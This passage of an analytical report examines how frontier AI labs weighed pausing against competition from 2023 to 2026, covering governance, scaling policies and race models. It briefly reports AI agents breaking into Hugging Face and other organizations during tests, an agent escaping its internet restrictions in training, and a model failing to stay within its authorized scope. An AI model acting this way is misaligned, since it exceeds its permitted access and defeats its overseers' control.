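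It also reflects how much money was available at the time. In March 2025, Anthropic had raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion, far less than it hoped to raise in the Gulf. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined the $13 billion round that September, and Abu Dhabi's MGX helped lead another in February 2026. By the time of the listing, investors were ordering far more shares than Anthropic had to sell, and it would have been hard to argue that the company needed any particular group of them.

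### Staff who own shares

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, many of whom own shares or have been promised some. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading. Most had to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, although the company allowed some earlier sales.

An employee with $5 million in shares who sold 10 percent would still hold $4.5 million. If the company announced a pause and the share price fell by a fifth, she would lose $900,000. She might oppose the pause for that reason, or leave for a rival whose shares were still rising. Some employees have promised their shares to charity, but even they may want a high price so they can give more away.

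It is unknown how much owning shares affects what employees want. Many of the lab employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" presumably did so despite owning shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, but signing a statement is a much smaller sacrifice than supporting a pause at one's own company.

### When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff and investors showed how much power they had without any votes on the board. On 17 November, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Investors had no right to choose or remove directors, because OpenAI had designed the structure to put its mission ahead of profit.

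Microsoft had invested roughly $13 billion in OpenAI. Within three days of Altman's dismissal, it offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Several investors also pressed for his return. On 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement to bring him back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

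Staff had a financial reason to sign the letter, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Many also admired Altman, feared that the company would collapse or objected to the board's refusal to explain itself. Nobody can tell from the letter how much each motive mattered. Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to leave more believable, because they could move together and continue their work with plenty of computing power.

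The available evidence doesn't support some people's description of the episode as a failed attempt to slow OpenAI down. Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive, said the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and concluded that it arose from a loss of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a former director, said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the question of candour was not entirely separate from safety.

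The episode is better evidence about who controls a developer than about what happens when a developer pauses. Whatever its legal powers, a board needs employees to carry out its decisions. If directors ordered a six-month pause with the chief executive's support and published the test results that prompted it, they might keep far more of the staff than OpenAI's board did. If the chief executive opposed the pause, they could expect much the same trouble as OpenAI's board had.

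### Structures meant to resist investors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's commercial arm has become one. Under Delaware law, directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This gives directors legal protection if they accept lower profits for the sake of safety. But it doesn't require them to slow down, and only shareholders can sue over how they strike that balance.

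Anthropic's independent Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power because its five trustees elect four of the seven directors. Those directors could withhold approval for a release or replace a chief executive who ignored them. But the founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters through a single special share. thezvi finds that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them.

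The trust becomes stronger if the founders leave. If the group that holds the special share has fewer than three founders for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Until the share disappears, Anthropic's resistance to commercial pressure depends largely on the founders. Each planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the listing, and they have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 percent of their wealth in the company.

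Anthropic also limits its suppliers' influence by giving Amazon and Google non-voting shares. These become ordinary shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them, but ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders either. An investor who wanted faster development would have to persuade the company or threaten to withhold future funding.

No published account of Anthropic's governance describes anyone using the trust, the company's public benefit status or its non-voting shares to slow development. The trustees might have influenced a decision in private, and a structure that discourages investors from making demands may do so without any visible sign. thezvi doubts that the trustees would act mainly on safety and describes the trust as a body for good corporate governance.

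The profits of Google's other businesses protect it in a different way, though less than they used to. By June 2026, Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for more AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Still, Google could slow its AI research without running out of money to pay staff, and its founders hold a majority of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Yet it continues to compete at the frontier, which suggests that a developer may keep racing even without pressure from funders.

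Google once used this freedom to hold back a product. It announced a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but did not release it to the general public. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's leaders told employees that a large company had more to lose if such a system gave false answers. They were more concerned about Google's reputation than about any catastrophe, and the company kept improving the technology. It announced its own public chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

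## What happened when developers pledged, conditioned or paused, 2023 to 2026

Google had never promised to hold LaMDA back, so it could rush out a public chatbot without breaking a promise. Anthropic tried to bind itself in advance. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out the conditions under which it would stop.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model moves up a level when it gains certain capabilities, and each level requires stricter safeguards. At the third level, for example, access to a model could substantially increase the risk of a catastrophic attack, so Anthropic would have to make it unlikely that criminals or terrorists could steal the model. If Anthropic could build a model but not protect it to the required standard,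 it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

Under its policy, Anthropic could almost never use its rivals' behavior as an excuse. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global disaster. Anthropic could also rewrite the policy, and Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

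In May 2025, Anthropic put its third-level safeguards into effect. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), issued the same month, still committed the company not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection.

That changed on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept a few promises that depend on competitors and apply once a model is "highly capable", meaning roughly that the model could double the pace of AI progress.

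| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| One rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

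No row in the table covers a close race against a careless rival, where keeping the old promise would have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic would now hold back when its rivals do, or when it is far enough ahead to lose little by waiting, which is how a player in an assurance game should behave. If it were ahead, it would delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", and it decides what counts as significant. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to be sure which situation it is in.

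In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company has that freedom without a policy, and rivals and customers cannot rely on Anthropic to use it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

### Anthropic's reasons

When Anthropic announced the change, it said it had put the third-level safeguards in place alone "at reasonable costs", but it feared it could not do the same at higher levels. RAND had concluded in a report that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that promised to pause until it met that standard might have to give up frontier development altogether.

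Anthropic gave two other reasons. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and rivals to act too, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. The second reason was that the US government had come to care more about competitiveness than safety.

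Ambiguous tests and a reluctant government are not costs of falling behind, but Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals carried on. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint that includes Kaplan's quotation, treats the policy change as the predictable result of a race.

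In Qi's model, an AI system improves with time, but the first firm to release gets more than half the market. Suppose quality after t years is 1 − e^(−t), firms discount the future at 10 percent a year and the first to release gets 60 percent of customers. A firm with no rivals would wait 2.4 years, until its system reached 91 percent of its potential. A firm that feared coming second would release after about nine months, at 51 percent.

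The hurry in the model results from its assumed reward for coming first, so the model isn't evidence that Anthropic faced such a reward. Qi also finds that voluntary commitments can hold if competitors can observe them and detect violations. By that reasoning, the old policy may have been weak because no rival had bound itself as tightly. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, but both later added escape clauses of their own.

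### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

When OpenAI (2025) revised its *Preparedness Framework*, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, in April 2025, it added a clause that lets it adjust its own safeguard requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written in its own framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

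This reasoning has some logic. If a terrorist can get help with a weapon from an unprotected model, blocking the same request on ChatGPT prevents less harm. Anthropic had rejected this reasoning in its 2023 footnote because it could lead to a race to the bottom.

Suppose safeguards are scored out of 100. Three labs score 90, and a fourth releases a model that scores 50. If each of the three chooses to stay just 5 points above the least careful developer, all three drop to 55, and a fifth company scoring 30 would lower them to 35. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not increase should prevent most of that fall, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met. It has to do so publicly, though, so outsiders can see whenever it uses the clause.

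### Real cost or convenient excuse?

Anthropic damaged its reputation by changing the policy. One critic, replying to Karnofsky in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the old policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and some now put no trust in any lab's promises. (Mowshowitz is the blogger who writes as thezvi.)

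A company is unlikely to accept that much criticism to escape a promise it expects to keep easily, so the change is fairly good evidence that Anthropic expected the old rules to become a serious burden. Anthropic had also already met the requirements that were manageable and dropped the ones that might not be, which is consistent with this explanation.

But we would see the same thing if Anthropic simply preferred growth. Investors had valued it at $380 billion less than two weeks earlier, which would have made a binding promise to stop awkward. Its executives had a strong incentive to believe that pausing alone would achieve nothing, whether or not that was true. Both readings could be correct, since pausing alone could have put Anthropic at a real disadvantage that the company also used as an excuse.

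The episode doesn't show how much Anthropic would have lost by pausing. In its review of the old policy, Anthropic mentions no pause, so there was no loss to measure. It has published no estimate of the customers, staff or funding it thought it would lose. Its fears would have been easier to take seriously if it had forecast a 40 percent fall in revenue than if it had forecast 4 percent.

### The conditions Anthropic put on military use

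Within days of loosening its promise to pause, Anthropic refused to loosen its rules against the US military using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had given Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The department wanted permission to use the models for any lawful purpose.

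On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for businesses with ties to foreign adversaries. Defense contractors would then have to keep Claude out of their military work. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* reports that the Pentagon ended its contracts with Anthropic.

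Spread evenly over two years, the Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or 0.7 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue that February. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, told a federal court in March that the designation put hundreds of millions of dollars of that year's expected revenue at risk, and that the loss could run into billions if the dispute drove away customers with no military business. Some customers had paused negotiations or asked for the right to cancel. Rao was trying to persuade a judge to suspend the designation, so his figures are probably toward the upper end of what Anthropic expected.

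On the day of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it would take up the work under an agreement to supply the military's classified networks. xAI had already accepted the department's terms. Altman said OpenAI's agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Critics pointed out that it still allowed any lawful use and relied partly on existing law to enforce those limits. OpenAI tightened the wording within days, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

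Anthropic kept its models out of the uses it objected to, but a competitor quickly replaced it and the military still had frontier AI. The dispute may have had some indirect effect, because OpenAI might not have publicized or strengthened its limits if Anthropic had quietly agreed.

Anthropic won its main court case. A judge in California blocked the government's actions in March and ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). In a separate challenge, a Washington appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Anthropic continued to warn investors about the dispute, though Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies routinely include such warnings. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include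 human extinction* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was still among the risk factors at the end of October.

The refusal also brought Anthropic favorable attention. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store that weekend. Anthropic's annualized revenue then rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the end of May, an average increase of about $300 million a day. At that rate, less than half a day of growth made up for the yearly value of the Pentagon contract.

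That growth shows that a developer with more demand than it can serve can withstand losing a customer. It doesn't show that holding to principles is profitable, because most of the growth would probably have happened anyway. The government could have hurt Anthropic far more if the designation had stood and other customers had left. The condition also concerned how the military used existing models, so Anthropic could keep it without slowing its research.

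### A model that Anthropic kept back

By then, Anthropic was also holding back its best model, Claude Mythos. Axios reports that on 7 April Anthropic revealed that the model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades. In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had withheld Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That quotation comes from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile account by a software developer.

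This is the longest recorded delay by a frontier developer in 2026, and it coincided with Anthropic's fastest growth. The company had too few computers to meet demand for its existing models, so releasing a larger one might have added less revenue than usual. It also gave selected organizations access to a preview from April. Amodei may be right that the delay used up part of a lead, but nobody outside the company can tell how much longer the lead would otherwise have lasted.

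### The halts of July to September 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing whether AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when a group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. OpenAI (2026) writes in *Path to Astra* that for two weeks it stopped some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

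Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July, when it said its models had breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

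According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped again after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused all other training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Three days after news of the pause, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

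| What the developer held back | Length | Trigger | What rivals released around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos | About four months, February to June | The model's skill at finding security flaws | Meta: Muse Spark |
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | The break-in at Hugging Face | xAI: Grok 4.6; Meta: Muse Glimmer |
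| Anthropic: external cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks, by the end of August | Followed breaches of three organizations | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September |
| Meta: a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security concerns | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra; Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 |
| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Open-ended, from about 25 September | An agent escaping its internet restrictions | Google: announced Gemini 4 Argon |
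| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved indefinitely | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | Google: more Gemini 4 models |

Each developer seems to have stopped because of problems in its own systems, and none announced that it was stopping because a rival had. This is only weak evidence against Fudenberg and Koh's prediction that restraint can spread, because rivals had little chance to respond. OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause on 18 August, after it had begun, and Anthropic's report came weeks after its first disclosure. A competitor that decided to match a two-week pause when it heard of it might have started after the first company had finished.

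The developers also kept selling and releasing products. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it reported its halts, and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

### Revenue and valuation around the pauses

Neither company's finances collapsed. The table uses the closest figures available, several of which come from unnamed sources.

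| | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | Over $40 billion, reported 13 August | Near $70 billion, reported 29 September |
| OpenAI's valuation | $852 billion in March | About $1.4 trillion, sought in late September |
| Anthropic's annualized revenue | Over $65 billion at the end of July | $67 billion, from third-quarter sales |
| Anthropic's valuation | $965 billion in May | About $1.5 trillion at its November listing |

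The Business Times published the first OpenAI revenue figure and Axios the second. A rise of about 75% in under seven weeks is suspiciously fast, and the two reports may define revenue differently. Reuters, citing one source, reported Anthropic's figure for July. Anthropic's later figure is the $16.8 billion that thezvi gives for the third quarter, multiplied by four. This annualized figure reflects average sales from July to September, so it would understate the rate at the end of September if sales were growing.

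The table is weak evidence that the pauses hurt Anthropic and helped OpenAI. Anthropic's growth slowed that quarter, but customers were judging models it had trained months earlier. Halting a training environment in August would affect models that customers could buy in the autumn or later, so September revenue could not yet reflect most of the damage.

The damage from a short pause would also be hard to see. Suppose a company's revenue doubles every year and a pause delays that growth by two weeks. Its revenue is then 2.6 percent lower than it would have been without the pause. For a company with annualized revenue of $40 billion, that is about $1 billion, far less than the uncertainty in the published figures. A delay of a full year would cut revenue in half, which would be easy to see.

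OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held something back within about three months, which makes the effects of each pause harder to separate and meant that none fell far behind the other two. This was closer to an accidental joint slowdown than to one lab holding back alone. Google and xAI were less affected, but a few weeks would have given them little time to win customers from those three.

After its agents broke into another company, OpenAI could expect customers, insurers and Congress to be angrier if it carried on as before. Pausing to fix the problem may therefore have hurt its business less than continuing would have. A lab would have much less reason to expect this if it paused because it feared a danger in a future model that its customers couldn't see.

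OpenAI sacrificed more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to sell within weeks. But it still had a competitive flagship in GPT-6 Astra, which it had just released. The day after the report about GPT-6.1, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at the $1.4 trillion valuation. These companies could evidently survive a brief, partial halt during rapid growth, but none of them has tried stopping frontier training for six months or a year while its rivals continued.

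### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic has since delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Its prospectus of 26 October mentioned a recent decision to put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security around the model and its alignment with human intentions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei says no safety or security incident was behind the decision.

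Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, postponed the full internal use of one model, and decided to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Amodei said the delay had freed staff for safety work and helped the company fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its systems. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

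In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's head still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He regards six weeks of lost progress as substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, losing six weeks now equals losing about twelve weeks at the earlier pace.

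Six weeks matters less in Gan's model, where arriving that late lowers the chance that one of three equal labs wins the prize from 33 to 31 percent. This assumes the lab finishes the full six weeks late, but Anthropic could recover some of the delay by using the time and computers well. Gan chose the value of a lead to fit the rest of the model, so Amodei may know better what six weeks is worth, though he also has an interest in making the sacrifice sound large.

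Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can tell whether the delay happened. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and Anthropic will decide when the security work is good enough. The same article concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. It also points out that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the models that would bring in money that quarter, were released on time on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's listing.

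Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but the rise can't be credited to the delay. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding the company to its global indexes that day, so funds that track them had to buy shares. The price had also been unusually volatile, and the week before it had fallen below the $83 offer price. Investors had known since October about a delay of more than a month.

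The October disclosure is more informative than the share price in November. Anthropic told investors about the delay before they placed their orders, and they still ordered far more shares than were on offer. They were willing to buy shares in a developer that had delayed its next model by about a month, at least when it had other new models to sell.

Rivals kept going. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile and not very reliable source. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI called on every frontier lab to promise never to build a superintelligence it could not control. OpenAI set no threshold or timetable, so the promise would not yet require anyone to slow down.

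People who think the danger is severe consider six weeks far too short. The AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China.

Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If the extension lasted several months while Google and OpenAI released stronger models, outsiders would have a much better idea of how many customers, employees and investors a developer loses by waiting.

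## Arrangements that lower the cost of moving first

Anthropic delayed its next model instead of offering to do so only if Google and OpenAI delayed theirs. A developer that delays first may lose ground to its rivals, can't be sure they will follow and may find it harder to raise money. The table sorts the main proposals by which of these problems they would ease.

| Proposal | What it mainly eases | How |
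|---|---|---|
| A pledge to slow down if enough rivals do | Loss to rivals | Nobody slows down until the others have signed |
| A legal speed limit | Loss to rivals | Every developer under the law slows down together |
| Publishing discoveries at once | Loss to rivals | Nobody can build up a lead |
| Outside evaluators inside each company | Doubt about rivals | Someone independent can check a promise |
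| Joint action by investors | Loss of funding | Investors agree to support a developer that slows down |
| Safety audits | None of them directly | Racing becomes less dangerous |
| A paid matchmaker between labs | None of them directly | Fees from joint projects pay for safety research |

### A pledge that waits for others

Suppose there are five developers. Each one that slows down loses 3 but reduces the shared danger, which benefits all five developers by 1 each. A developer that slows down alone ends up with 1 − 3 = −2, but if all five slow down, each gets 5 − 3 = 2.

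Suppose a developer promises to slow down if at least three others make the same promise. If only two others do, the pledge doesn't take effect and the developer loses nothing. If three do, all four slow down and each gets 4 − 3 = 1.

The fifth developer then has little reason to join. It gets 4 by racing while the others slow down, but only 2 by slowing down with them. If the pledge required all five to sign, refusing would cancel it and leave the fifth developer with 0, so it would do better to sign. But a single company that thought the danger was small could then block the pledge.

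Signing a pledge to pause jointly has some financial cost. If investors think a joint pause would lower a company's value by 10 percent and see a 20 percent chance of one, the shares should fall by about 2 percent. A pledge that nobody expects to take effect has no such cost, but it also gives rivals no reason to change their plans.

Once the pledge takes effect, each developer has a reason to cheat, just as a lab in Gan's model would gain by racing while its rivals nearly halted. The signatories would therefore need to agree on how slowly to go and who would check that they complied, and Hassabis did not settle either point in his answer in Davos.

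GovAI published an earlier scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, in which developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. It has four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, or let one auditor test all their models and pause together if any model fails. Governments could also require the tests and pauses by law.

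If companies share an auditor and all stop when one company's model fails, that company has less reason to hide a bad result, because its rivals won't carry on without it. But the rivals would have to stop because of somebody else's model, and they might dispute the result or refuse to join.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

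Anthropic committed on its own to letting evaluators in. They would report incidents, examine how the company trained its models and check whether it kept its safety commitments. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Letting them in doesn't slow a company's research much, so Anthropic could go first without falling far behind its competitors. The evaluators could also confirm that a company had kept a promise to slow down, but only once it has made one.

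The other two steps depend on other companies and governments. Amodei wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would require government support.

He had seen little use for extra time in 2023 because, he wrote, studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now learn from their failures. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

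Altman agreed with the call to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. His pledge matched only the first step of Anthropic's plan. Musk replied "Dario is right", but neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Holding back products in this way would not affect the race in research.

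Anthropic has kept at least part of its promise. Since mid-October, it has given six METR researchers access similar to an employee's, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Both companies have also kept releasing frontier models. They say they intend to slow down rather than stop, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

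### From a company's rule to a law

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for rules that would bind his rivals too. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists them as mandatory risk assessments, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model can help build its successors, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further.

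Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, during which it may still use a new model for safety research. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. If a lab finished a new frontier model every three months, it would go without its newest model's help for about 15 percent of the time under Anthropic's rule, and for between two thirds and nearly all of the time under the proposed law. It could still use older models.

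Anthropic can accept a 14-day wait even if its rivals don't wait at all. It would find a 90-day wait much harder to accept alone, which is a good reason to ask for a law. The new Democratic-majority Congress may be more willing to pass one, but Punto Informatico points out that Trump could veto it.

Some politicians want to go much further. Representative Greg Casar replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so. Amodei answers that authoritarian states might build such AI first and that AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined. If Amodei would still say no, rivalry isn't Anthropic's only reason to keep developing AI.

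### The employees' letter

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July asked for less than Amodei later did. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they wanted Washington to back international work on the technology and rules that a deliberate slowdown would require. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch on 28 July and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, wrote about it.

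Fortune reported that the open letter's signatories included Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI also endorsed the effort as a company. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said AI development might one day speed up so much the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. OpenAI gave no date, speed or trigger, so the statement doesn't work as a conditional pledge.

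The letter may still have reduced each company's doubts about the others. In the two-developer assurance game with a shared danger of 3, holding back is the better choice once a developer thinks its rival is more than two thirds likely to do the same. If the letter raised that estimate from 60 to 70 percent, the developer would do better to hold back. But chief scientists don't decide alone how fast their companies go, so their signatures don't amount to company policy.

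The letter also matters within each company. OpenAI's staff forced out most of its board in 2023 by threatening to leave. A chief executive who sees that hundreds of employees want the option of slowing down has less reason to fear that a pause would drive them away.

### Why the White House accord leaves the race running

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

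Gan argues that raising every lab's safety share won't slow the race, because each lab still chooses how much computing power to put into capability research and gains as much as before by getting ahead. To see how much safety work could achieve without a speed limit, he raises that share above the usual 5 percent and lets the labs choose their research share again.

| Computing power spent on safety | Research share when labs race | Chance of catastrophe when labs race | Chance under a common speed rule |
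|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

At a 25 percent safety share, labs learn about safety roughly 1.6 times as fast. By Gan's formulas, that would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 46 percent if they kept their research share at 50 percent. But each month of delay now prevents less danger, while the prize for coming first is unchanged, so labs put all their remaining computing power into research, which brings the chance back up to 53.6 percent.

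A reduction from 75 to 53.6 percent is still worth having, and it is slightly larger than what one lab achieves with a near halt, which lowers the chance to 57 percent. But the accord doesn't require anyone to spend 25 percent on safety, and Gan's model can't show how well the audits will work. Auditors could also help enforce a speed limit later, if companies or Congress adopted one.

After the accord, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". The remark is in a critic's list of complaints that thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A company that believes this will see falling behind as a safety problem, and an audit gives it no reason to think otherwise.

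### Publishing discoveries at once

Labs would have much less reason to race if they couldn't keep their discoveries to themselves. In Gan's ideal version of open source, every lab publishes each advance in capabilities immediately, so all of them work from the same frontier.

Suppose one of three labs does more research. Its discoveries help all three labs finish earlier by the same amount, so its chance of winning the prize stays at one third. They also make all three labs' systems more dangerous. The lab therefore weighs the full danger from its research against the small benefit of everyone finishing earlier. Someone setting a common rule for all three labs would make the same comparison, so on average the labs slow as much as they would under that rule, nearly to a halt.

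Real releases fall short of this ideal in three ways. Labs often publish late. With Gan's numbers, keeping a three-month lead over two evenly matched rivals would raise a lab's chance of winning from 33 to 39 percent, so the lab would again have a reason to hurry. Labs also keep some research private, and they can speed that part up. Finally, foreign rivals can read whatever the labs publish, a problem Gan leaves out of the model.

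If only one lab published its discoveries, its rivals would gain them and it would get none of theirs in return. Labs would therefore need to agree on openness, much as they would on a slowdown.

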